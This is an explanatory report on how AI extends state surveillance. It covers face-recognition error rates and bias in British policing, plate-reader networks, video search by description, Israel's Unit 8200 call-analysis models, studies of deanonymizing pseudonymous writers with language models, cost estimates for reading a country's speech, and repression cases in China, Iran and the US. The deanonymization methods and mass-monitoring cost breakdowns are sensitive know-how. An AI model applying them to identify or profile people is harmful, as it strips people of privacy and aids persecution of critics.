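At a threshold of 0.80, the software for searching stored photographs returned a false match in 5.5 percent of searches for black volunteers who weren't in the collection, compared with 4.0 percent for Asian volunteers and 0.04 percent for white ones. The rate was highest for black women, at 9.9 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for black men. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found only 87 percent of the black volunteers who were in the collection, compared with 91 percent of the white and 98 percent of the Asian ones.

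British police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match dropped from 56 to 14 percent, and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The chiefs reversed the order a month after giving it, according to police documents that Wilding and Boffey cite in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

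In the laboratory, even the strictest threshold removed only about 8 percent of the correct matches. So either most of the matches the police lost were false, or real pictures of suspects are so much worse than the laboratory's that the strict threshold removed correct matches too. The published figures don't show which is true, and the Home Office has refused to say what threshold the police now use.

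Better software may remove much of this dilemma. The biased version was an old one, and the laboratory found no significant difference between groups in the Home Office's chosen replacement. The new software made every correct match and no false ones across a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. But the test used clear photographs, so the results may not hold for a suspect filmed on a dark street.

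There is less evidence on live recognition because false alerts are so rare. Eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's 2025 report involved black people. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that the force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. But if black people made up less than about 44 percent of those passing the cameras, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance less than once in 40 times. At the 2021 census, 13.5 percent of Londoners were black. The share is higher in some of the places where the Met sends its vans, but it would have to be far higher for the imbalance to be statistically insignificant.

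This may be due to who is on the watchlist rather than to bias in the software. People tend to look more like others of their own ethnic group, so a watchlist with many black faces will produce more false alerts for black passers-by. Either cause has much the same effect on the person an officer stops.

False alerts also fall repeatedly on the same people. In the laboratory's 2026 test, all seven false alerts at the threshold some police use came from three volunteers. Someone who resembles a wanted person will still resemble them at the next camera. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime whom the Met's cameras wrongly identified, says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

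### Number plates and the shared search

Cars are easier to identify than people because governments designed number plates to be unique and legible, and drivers who cover them break the law. A plate reader doesn't have to guess whether two faces are alike, but it can confuse similar characters, and it identifies the car, not the driver.

Flock Safety, a company based in Atlanta, runs the best-known network of plate readers in the United States. Its cameras photograph every vehicle that passes. Software reads the plate and records the time, the place, and the vehicle's make, colour and distinguishing features, such as a roof rack or a bumper sticker. An officer can ask for an alert when a particular car appears, or look up where it has been. Officers can also search by partial plate or description.

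Flock deletes the records after 30 days by default, though customers can agree on a different period and some states set their own. New Hampshire requires police to delete most plate scans within three minutes. Police can download a record and keep it longer with a case file.

The Met's face cameras delete the data of people who aren't on the watchlist, so officers can't later check whether one of those people walked past. Flock's customers can search for earlier sightings because they hold a record of everyone who drove past. A month of sightings may show where a driver works, worships and spends the night, though a single one reveals little.

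The network becomes much more powerful when agencies share it. A police force that installs Flock cameras can let other forces search them, either by choosing specific forces or by joining a wider pool, and it gains access to other agencies' cameras in return. A town council that approves a dozen cameras for local burglaries may therefore not realize that its police will be able to search cameras across much of the country, and that distant forces will be able to search the town's.

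In May 2025 an officer in a Texas sheriff's department searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the United States for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family had been worried about her safety. The officer did not have to ask each agency that owned the cameras. Ball points to another case, in which police used Flock to track a man across state lines and create a pretext for searching his car for cannabis.

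### Searching video in plain words

Faces and license plates are useful because they lead to a name. Most of what a camera records can't be linked to a name so directly. Until recently, finding anything else in the footage meant watching it or training software to detect one particular thing, such as a person climbing a fence.

Models that handle both pictures and text have changed this. One common method extends the idea behind face recognition. Engineers train a network on captioned pictures so that it produces similar lists of numbers for a picture and a sentence describing it. A police force can run its footage through the network once and store the lists. When an officer types "man in a yellow jacket carrying a ladder", the software turns the sentence into a list too and finds the frames with the most similar lists. The engineers don't have to anticipate a search for ladders. Flock already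 offers its customers this kind of search for vehicles.

Such a search doesn't require a face. If a protester wears a mask, an officer can still look for her green rucksack, follow it from one camera to the next and read the plate of the car she gets into. Rules that apply only to face recognition would not cover most of those steps.

Another method is to give a model a stretch of video and ask it questions, such as whether anyone has fallen over or started a fight. Ellison's plan for police cameras would require this. The method allows the police to search for a kind of behaviour first and find the suspects afterwards. An operator could ask for an alert whenever someone collapses on a railway platform, or whenever more than ten people gather outside a ministry. Whether a government could afford to do this for every camera depends on the price of running the models.

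Ball imagines an American protest where the government has loaded organisers' faces into its systems and gets an alert when any of them crosses a police line. He argues that all the technology for this is already in wide use. London's results support his claim about recognising faces, provided the police have decent photographs. They give weaker support to the rest of his scenario, in which AI also analyses many sources in real time and advises officers on whom to seize. Each part may work in a controlled demonstration but still fail often when a crowd is moving and the police have seconds to act.

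### What is still hard to see

The laboratory ran its live test in favorable conditions. Every day of filming was bright and sunny, and volunteers were told not to bunch together or look down at their phones as they approached the camera, though many people walk down Oxford Street looking at theirs. Even so, the recognition rate ranged from 84 percent on one day to 93 percent on another. That spread is slightly wider than the gap between white men (86 percent) and black men (94 percent), who had the lowest and highest rates when the laboratory grouped people by both ethnicity and sex. The software would probably miss more people in rain or a dense crowd, and someone who wants to avoid recognition can look at the ground.

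General models also struggle with poor images, and in late 2026 even the best of them are less reliable at perceiving a picture than at reading text. They can miscount people who overlap or misidentify a small object in someone's hand. Specialised detectors make similar mistakes. 404 Media noted in its reply to Ellison that AI weapon scanners in American schools have flagged notebooks as weapons and missed real weapons. These errors matter less in a search by description, because an officer can look through 50 results and discard the wrong ones. But an automatic alarm sends someone out based on a single result, and if the event is rare, most alarms may be false.

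Intentions are harder still to detect, and sharper cameras won't help much. A man who runs out of a shop may be a thief or late for a bus, and the pictures could be identical. Emotions are hard to detect for the same reason. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed the psychological research in 2019, found that people scowl only about 30 percent of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Software can therefore detect scowls very accurately and still fail to identify who is angry. The error rate of a detector of hostile intent is also difficult to measure, because the police rarely learn what the people they stopped would have done.

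A government that only wants to know where people go can work around many of these weaknesses. If a camera misses a wanted person 11 percent of the time and the errors are independent, two cameras will both miss that person about 1 percent of the time. In practice the errors are not fully independent, since a sunhat that hides a face from one camera will probably hide it from the next. But few people wear the same hat every day for a month, and most people also drive a car or carry a phone, which can be tracked too.

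## How does AI read communications and join scattered records, and at what cost?

A camera can show that two people met, but usually not what they said. To learn that, a government needs their communications, and it may already hold more than it can use. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed how much data the National Security Agency (NSA), America's eavesdropping agency, was collecting. The agency then struggled to show Congress results. Ball, who worked on the story for the *Guardian*, writes that it could point only to its help in catching one donation of $8,500 to al-Shabab, a Somali militant group. He thinks the NSA had collected more than it could analyse. The data may also have contained few plots, which better software would not change.

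### From keywords to questions

A keyword search only finds words, but a language model can answer questions about what messages mean, such as whether the writer is frightened of someone or whether two men who keep discussing a wedding are using the word as code.

Speech recognition turns recorded calls into text. A model then summarizes the text in a few lines, translating it first if the officer doesn't know the language. The model can also be instructed to assess the conversation, for example by rating how likely the speaker is to join a protest.

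Mistakes carry over from one step to the next. If the speech recogniser gets a name wrong, the translation and the summary will also contain the wrong name. The summary will still read smoothly, and an officer who sees only the summary has no reason to doubt it.

### Israel's Unit 8200

The most detailed account of a state doing this to a whole population concerns the Palestinians of the West Bank and Gaza. In August 2025 the *Guardian* exposed the use of Microsoft's cloud by Unit 8200, the Israeli army's rough equivalent of the NSA. *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, +972 Magazine's joint investigation with the *Guardian* and the Hebrew site Local Call, gives the fullest version of the story. It draws on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and leaked Microsoft documents.

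The project grew out of a wave of stabbings in 2015. Many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services. Yossi Sariel, an intelligence officer who later ran Unit 8200, wrote that such a person sometimes doesn't know a day beforehand that he will attack, which leaves an agency with no suspect to follow. According to an officer who served under him, Sariel's solution was "tracking everyone, all the time".

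The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. In late 2021 Sariel met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and engineers from both organisations then built a separate area for the unit within Azure. After that, the unit could store the calls of millions of people. Several sources said the goal was "a million calls an hour".

By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. The documents don't show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. If all of it were speech, 100,000 people, more than the Stasi employed, would need a full working year to listen to it.

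Software does much of the listening instead. One of the unit's systems, called "noisy message", collects Palestinians' text messages and rates how dangerous each one is. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, from March 2025, describes small language models that transcribe calls and translate them into Hebrew. Two sources said the army uses these models to identify people who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Another source described a model that looks for words suggesting "troublemaking". According to Fortune, the Associated Press separately reported that the army transcribes and translates intercepted material on Azure and can cross-check it with its own targeting systems.

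Unit 8200 also set out to build its own large language model. Existing models could handle the standard Arabic of newspapers but not spoken dialects, and transcripts of ordinary phone calls hardly exist online. The unit had millions of recorded conversations, and one source said it trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic. Even a call telling a friend to come outside was useful as an example of how people talk. The army therefore used the calls of people it did not suspect to build a tool that might later cast suspicion on them.

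Some employees of AI21 Labs worked on the model as army reservists. Ori Goshen, a co-founder of the company, said the model's main benefit was finding facts scattered across many sources. An officer could ask it whether two people had ever met. Goshen conceded that the answers often make no sense. The unit was still training the model in late 2024, and +972's sources did not make clear whether the army had begun to use it.

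The smaller models had already changed who could order an arrest. Commanders who know no Arabic can read the intercepts in Hebrew and pick suspects without waiting for the unit's language centres. One source said some arrests happen only because a commander has set a target of 100 a month. Several sources said a vague suspicion is often enough to hold a Palestinian in administrative detention. This lasts six months without charge or trial, and the army can extend it. Other officers told +972 Magazine that the system had saved Israeli lives by picking up people who talked of becoming martyrs. One who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wants to arrest someone and lacks a good enough reason, it looks for one in the stored data.

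Most of this comes from sources the reporters do not name. The army's denial that Microsoft had stored or processed data for it is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own findings. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told staff that the company had found evidence for parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including the Dutch storage and the use of AI services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms those findings. But the investigators examined only Microsoft's business records, not the army's files, so claims about what the recordings contain still depend on the sources. The evidence that the language model exists is stronger, because the officer leading the project described it at a public conference in Tel Aviv in 2024.

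### How harmless records become a profile

A government that cannot intercept calls can still learn a lot from records of where people go and what they buy or look up. Each record may be harmless on its own, but a few of them together usually match only one person.

In the United States, a postcode, a date of birth and a sex are enough to single out 87 percent of the population, according to research by Latanya Sweeney. An average American postcode has about 8,000 residents, and there are about 58,000 combinations of sex and birth date among people under 80, so most residents share theirs with nobody else in their postcode. Movements are even more distinctive. Thousands of people pass through a station at eight on a Monday morning, but few of them are also at the same gym on Tuesday and the same church on Sunday. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four places and times were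 enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

A record can single someone out without naming them. The name comes from another record that shares a detail with the first. A phone that spends every night at one address probably belongs to someone who lives there. Ball gives the example of a person who connects an anonymous TikTok account to a shop for a discount, or uses an X account just once to log in to a delivery service. Either link can tie the account to a real name and perhaps a home address.

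After that, every new record adds to the profile of a known person. One visit to a hospital means little, but three a week for a year suggest a serious illness. Bang and Gallagher, in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, report that American agencies, including the Defense Department, have bought location and browsing data from brokers, who get much of it from advertising marketplaces. The agencies generally treat these purchases as not requiring a warrant. Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, told Bang and Gallagher that location data can suggest someone's political beliefs, or show that they have been talking to a lawyer or a reporter.

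Language models can link records that share no phone number or account, because they can read messy text and infer details about its writer. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) warned that powerful AI could turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

Such a picture would mix facts with guesses. Location data can show that a phone was outside a mosque on Friday, but its owner may have been visiting the bakery next door. Sauvik Das, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, told Bang and Gallagher that language models can infer personality traits and likely political orientation. If the software describes someone as "devout" in a profile, a later reader may not realise that this is an unchecked guess.

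### What ordinary posts give away

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of how well AI can guess personal details from what people write. The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 users of Reddit, a large discussion site where most people write under pseudonyms. They read the comments themselves and recorded what they could work out about each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. Then they asked nine language models to do the same.

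The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95 percent of the time. The work had taken the researchers about 112 hours. They estimated that the models did it 240 times faster, which would be about half an hour, and at a hundredth of the cost.

One comment complained about always getting stuck at a nasty junction "waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a turn across traffic from the far side of the road, a particular feature of driving in Melbourne, and GPT-4 named the city. Software that removes names and addresses would leave the sentence unchanged, and the models could still infer many traits from text that such software had cleaned.

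The researchers took the comments behind the 85 percent figure from forums where personal details were likely to come up, so an average user would give away less. They also had no way to ask the writers, so they counted an answer as correct if it matched a human reader's conclusion. Where the reader was wrong, a model could score by making the same mistake. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a 2023 model could replace a human profiler than of how often either is right.

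### Putting a name to a pseudonym

Many people fit the description of a nurse of about 40 in Melbourne. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could go further and identify a writer by name.

Researchers selected 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the AI's answers could be checked. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from what they knew of each user, and gave the rest to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a government could try a million accounts for $1 million to $4 million.

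In a second test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The software first found the accounts with the most similar biographical details, and then a stronger model compared the most likely ones. When the system was set to answer only if it was confident enough to be right 99 percent of the time, it still found 45 percent of the people. An older method, once used to identify people from their anonymous film ratings on Netflix, found 0.1 percent.

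The software identifies a smaller share of people as the number of accounts grows, but the decline is slow. At 90 percent accuracy, it found 68 percent of people among 1,000 accounts and 55 percent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extended that trend and estimated that it would find 27 percent among 100 million. What people write matters more than the number of accounts. In a test on Reddit's film forums, the software matched two halves of a person's activity 3 percent of the time when the halves had one film in common and 48 percent of the time when they had ten or more.

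The researchers acknowledge that these people, who had published their own names, were much easier to find than most people who use a pseudonym. The LinkedIn test also guaranteed that everyone the software looked for had a profile it could find. Police trying to identify whoever wrote an anonymous post can't be sure of that. If the writer has no public profile, any name the software produces belongs to somebody else, just as a face search returns a stranger when the right photograph isn't in the collection.

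*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) suggests how much the identification rate depends on which people are chosen. Wen and Li generated 822 fictional interviews about work, each based on a real person who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, and removed the names. With web search, the best models identified 47 to 48 percent of the people. When they tried 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, Wen and Li could verify only 43 identifications, or 3.4 percent. The true figure may be higher, because they had no answer key for these interviews, but it is probably far below half.

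Hiding is difficult for someone whom the models can identify. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified. At least one model still identified 85 percent of the subjects. Replacing true details with false ones worked better and halved the models' average accuracy, though several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Two of the five best set-ups used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run themselves, so a government would not need an AI company's consent.

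The newest experiments no longer use web search. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single piece of writing and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55 percent of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews written for a machine learning conference in 2020. It also gave the username behind 69 percent of comments by very active Reddit users. When it reported confidence of 25 percent or more, it was right 87 percent of the time.

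The Stasi tried to identify anonymous letter writers by comparing their handwriting with samples. The models rely on each person's published writing, which they absorbed in training, so they are almost useless against people who have published little. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified fewer than 2 percent of texts by writers it labeled unfamiliar. Academics, journalists and people who argue a lot on forums are the most exposed, and governments that want to silence critics will be interested in many of these people. Deleting old posts does not remove them from models that have already been trained, and Desai and colleagues found that having an AI rewrite a text only partly protects the writer.

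A government with an archive of private messages could get around this limit by comparing an anonymous leaflet with the texts everyone in town has sent to relatives. None of the experiments above gave a model such an archive to search, so they don't show how well this would work.

### What it would cost to watch and read everything

AI companies charge for their models by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Software also turns pictures into tokens, so the price per token gives a rough idea of what it would cost to have a model look at everything a country's cameras record or read everything its people say.

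In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimated in March what it would cost to have AI process footage from American cameras. He assumed that there were 100 million cameras and that a freely available model cost $0.10 per million tokens. If the model processes one frame every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens per frame, each camera requires about 3.15 billion tokens a year. That costs $315 per camera, or $31.5 billion for all of them.

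Patel also expected the price of a given level of ability to keep falling tenfold each year, as Altman had estimated. At that rate, the same work would cost a little under $6 billion by December 2026. A frame every ten seconds is enough to notice a crowd gathering or a van that hasn't moved all day, but it could easily miss a punch. To catch the beatings that Larry Ellison wants to detect, a model might need at least a frame a second, which would multiply the cost by ten. A cheap motion detector would lower it again, since many cameras film empty car parks all night.

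Speech is far cheaper to process because people produce much less of it. If each of 330 million Americans says 16,000 words a day, that comes to 5.8 million words per person a year, or about 7.8 million tokens. At Patel's price, a model would process them for 78 cents per person, or about $260 million a year for the whole country.

A cheap model might miss a good deal, however. Desai and colleagues give a late 2026 figure for a much stronger one, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. It cost them $27 per 1,000 documents averaging 751 words, or about $36 per million words, including a written explanation of each verdict. At that rate, reading everything Americans say would cost $69 billion a year, roughly 270 times as much as the quick reading.

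A government would have little reason to pay that, because it could have the cheap model read everything and pass the most interesting 1 percent to the strong one.

| What the software examines | Price assumed | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds | $0.10 per million tokens (March 2026) | $31.5 billion |
| The same cameras, one frame a second | $0.10 per million tokens (March 2026) | $315 billion |
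| All speech of 330 million people, cheap model | $0.10 per million tokens (March 2026) | $260 million |
| All speech, GPT-6.1 Sol | $36 per million words (late 2026) | $69 billion |
| All speech, cheap model first, then Sol on 1 percent | Both of the above | $950 million |

A weakness of the combined method is that the strong model never processes what the cheap model misses. Still, $950 million is less than $3 per person. Bostrom allowed about $140 per person a year for his scheme to monitor everyone.

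These figures cover only the reading, and somebody has to record the speech first. Most conversations happen face to face, where telephone companies can't record them. Bostrom's answer was to have people wear microphones around their necks. A state that monitored only calls and messages would have less to record, but many messaging apps encrypt messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. To read those messages, the state would have to break into phones, order companies to weaken the encryption, or get invited into the conversations. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that pose as local activists for months until real activists let them into their private groups, where they can read encrypted messages like any other member.

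Storage is a smaller obstacle, at least for text. A year's transcript of everything Americans say would take up about 11,500 terabytes, almost exactly what the Israeli military kept on Microsoft's Dutch servers. The audio would need about a thousand times as much space. Israel's experience suggests that real projects cost more than these estimates. +972 Magazine found that in 2023 Microsoft expected its work with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Even $200 million would be about $7 a year for each Palestinian in the West Bank and Gaza, compared with 78 cents for the quick reading. One source said that the unit could have bought its own servers for much less.

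The hardest cost to estimate is following up what the software finds. If it flagged one American in a thousand each year, investigators would have 330,000 people to look into. At 40 hours per person, that would take about 6,600 full-time investigators. A state that must prove its case in court has to do this work, but the Israeli army can skip most of it in the West Bank, where a vague suspicion is often enough.

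## How do governments behave once they have it?

According to an Israeli army officer, the army sometimes searches its stored phone calls for a reason to arrest someone it already wants to arrest. A single case can't show whether surveillance leads governments to arrest more people. Better evidence comes from China, where local authorities acquired surveillance systems at different times, so researchers could compare places that had them with places that did not.

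### Face recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether Chinese police buy face recognition in response to unrest, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. They tracked both every quarter in China's prefectures, the administrative areas between a province and a county. They measured unrest using GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports, which listed 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To measure purchases, they searched about three million government contracts and found some 28,000 between public security agencies and face recognition companies.

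The police did buy more after unrest. When unrest rose by about 18 events, or one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by roughly 0.7 of a contract, or 0.20 standard deviations. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

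Some other change, such as a local economic crisis, might still have caused both the unrest and the spending. The researchers therefore looked at the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day but gives the police little other reason to buy software. When they counted only the unrest that local weather helped predict, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather can also hurt incomes and tax revenue, but allowing for both made little difference.

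It is harder to tell whether the software worked, because the police buy the most of it where people protest most. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually brings more protest had a weaker effect in prefectures with more face recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in the software cut the effect by about a quarter. Where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras without the software made no difference, as one would expect if nobody was watching the footage.

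This second result is less certain than the first. The one-quarter reduction is only weakly statistically significant in two of the four reported versions of the analysis. Although the weather is random, the amount of software in a prefecture is not, and a police force that buys a lot of it may have become more repressive in other ways, which could explain the reduction. Some checks count against that explanation. Face recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, and allowing for earlier police hiring barely changed the result.

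A fall in reported protests could mean that people were afraid to join them or that the police had already detained the organisers. The study can't separate the two. Beraja and colleagues point out that it also doesn't show that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

Researchers found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. The Stasi, by contrast, had needed more staff to watch more people.

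### Arrests and public spending

A ruler who fears an uprising can lock up opponents or try to keep the population content. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that surveillance makes locking up opponents more attractive. A ruler who doesn't know which citizens are the most hostile has to fund welfare and other public services for everyone so that moderate critics won't join the radicals. Once the police can identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper.

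Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that the Chinese government approved in 2001. Its first phase linked population records to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. Many people with a grievance against local officials travel to Beijing to petition the central government. An official told Xu that if a petitioner on a police blacklist booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

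About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared the two groups and found that security spending grew by 3.6 to 11.6 percent more in counties that had the system early. The range comes from two statistical methods that tend to err in opposite directions. Some of the extra money may have paid to run the system, so the spending is weaker evidence of repression than the number of arrests.

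The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties and districts received in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Pilot counties then each had 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the others. The average was only 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. That is about 66 more prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, though the true figure is probably higher because nobody outside the police knows of every case. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

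Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties that installed surveillance cameras early. Some measures of public services and farm production there, including hospital beds, were 2.4 to 12 percent lower than they would otherwise have been.

Xu's method assumes that the two groups of counties would have followed the same path without the cameras. Two facts support this: their numbers of political prisoners had moved almost identically before 2012, and past political arrests didn't predict which counties became pilots. So police in the pilot counties seem to have arrested more people because they had the means to find them, rather than because they already faced more dissent.

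The gap in arrests had closed by 2017. The police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or dissidents may have learned to hide, but Xu had no data to show which. Most of the systems in the study came before modern AI, so the study is evidence about what an autocracy does with better information of any kind.

### From a software alert to a camp

The harshest documented use of surveillance software is in Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and picks out people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' phone app for its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The app treated people as suspicious for using too much electricity, avoiding the front door or having WhatsApp on their phones.

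According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. About two-thirds of those listed lost their freedom. Officers can't have investigated many of them carefully in that time.

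China's most intrusive surveillance methods began in Xinjiang and then spread to regions where the Han majority lives, according to *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025). In late 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns. Police later visited the homes of protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, and warned them not to protest again.

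A warning at the door is a much milder response than a camp, but it also tells the protester that a mask didn't help.

### What Chinese police want from newer AI

Chinese cities have begun to combine their surveillance data in systems called "city brains". The one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, had at least 290,000 cameras in 2021 and also tracks things like rubbish collection and park visitor numbers. In a 2023 purchasing document, one of Pudong's towns asked for software to find illegally parked cars and bicycles drying on the street. The software also had to monitor gatherings of people and raise an alarm, though the document didn't specify which ones.

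Purchasing documents like this one are good evidence of what officials want but weaker evidence of what the software does. Ryan and colleagues warn that both the police and their suppliers have reasons to exaggerate. Many police forces announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, and their claims call for the same caution. One county force in Gansu province said its version could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. Prison officials in Fujian province said they were using DeepSeek to predict trends from inmates' communications and family backgrounds. A prison in Guangzhou has used cameras that flag angry-looking inmates for a visit from a psychologist. Scowling is an unreliable sign of anger, so some of those visits were probably unnecessary.

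*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) analyses leaked internal documents from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of the "Great Firewall", China's system for filtering the internet. Geedge's researchers were exploring how language models could combine people's location histories, social ties and browsing into profiles of anyone considered "harmful", and predict what those people would do next. But by 2024 the researchers were complaining of a shortage of chips and had turned to older methods. Benson and Goldstein, who want the United States to restrict chip sales to China, say it is unclear how well any of this works.

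AI's role in Chinese censorship is better established. Software scans huge numbers of posts and deletes banned material within seconds. China's largest technology companies sell this software to smaller ones, which must by law censor their own users. Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still need people to make political and cultural judgements that the software gets wrong.

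The government is also paying for models that can understand Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Minorities have had some accidental protection from automated reading because companies have little commercial reason to build good models for so few customers, and the state-funded models would remove that protection.

### What OpenAI found in its users' requests

OpenAI has published several reports on ChatGPT accounts that it banned and linked to the Chinese state. The company promotes American "democratic AI" as the alternative to China's, and its reports cover only what people typed into ChatGPT. But officials probably didn't expect others to read their requests, so they were less likely to be boasting than when they announced a new system.

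OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted help promoting a "probe" that would scan Facebook, X, Reddit and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content. Another user asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. That proposal resembles what the Golden Shield did to petitioners. Neither person asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used either tool.

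OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party at home and abroad. According to one report, a single province had 300 operators. Others mentioned the use of Chinese AI models, running on local computers, to monitor and profile targets.

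OpenAI's investigators found some traces of these operations on the open internet, including fake obituaries and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive. They couldn't check the claim that operators had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident in the United States, or the claim about the size of the workforce. Much of the online work achieved little. By the user's count, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments.

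In a later case, accounts that used the vocabulary of China's police asked ChatGPT for a system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and download their videos for analysis. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data but none on collecting it, according to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026).

### Iran's automatic warnings

Iran requires women to cover their hair in public, a law that millions of them openly break. Since the protests of 2022, the authorities have relied increasingly on cameras and phones to enforce it. In June 2023 the police said that in two months they had sent almost a million text messages warning of women seen in cars without a headscarf, confiscated about 2,000 cars, and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts.

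A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 on Nazer, an Iranian phone app that lets police officers and approved members of the public report a woman in a car for not covering her hair. They enter the time, place and number plate, and the system warns the car's owner that the police may impound it. The mission also described drones that watched for women with uncovered hair, and face recognition at the gate of a university in Tehran.

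The messages and confiscations are well documented. The government has said it can identify women by their faces, but how often the police do this is less clear. Number plates are easier to use, and they lead the police to the car's owner, who may be the woman's father or a taxi driver. That may suit the authorities, because it gives other people a reason to make her cover her hair.

These penalties take few officers to enforce, since software can send a million warnings almost as easily as one. But many women in Tehran have continued to go out without a headscarf despite automatic enforcement.

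### Immigration enforcement in the United States

The Department of Homeland Security probably has the broadest known surveillance of people inside the United States of any American agency. Its Immigration and Customs Enforcement agency (ICE) arrests and deports migrants. *American Dragnet* (2022), a Georgetown University report, found that ICE had used face recognition to search the driving-licence photographs of about one in three adults in the country. Most of those adults were citizens, whom ICE has no power to deport.

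In 2025, 404 Media reported that ICE officers could photograph someone on the street with an app called Mobile Fortify and search government photographs for a match. A Department of Homeland Security document said that people could not refuse the scan and that the government would keep the pictures for 15 years, even those of citizens.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2023 that ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had all used phone location data bought from brokers without following the department's privacy rules. This is stronger evidence than an outside accusation, because the inspector general could examine the agencies' files.

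There is less first-hand evidence about the surveillance of critics. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, a 2026 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, cites a report that Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of face recognition and social media monitoring. Those watched reportedly include protesters, journalists and legal observers as well as immigrants. The essay argues that the real aim of such systems is often social control, but it cites no internal department document stating that aim.

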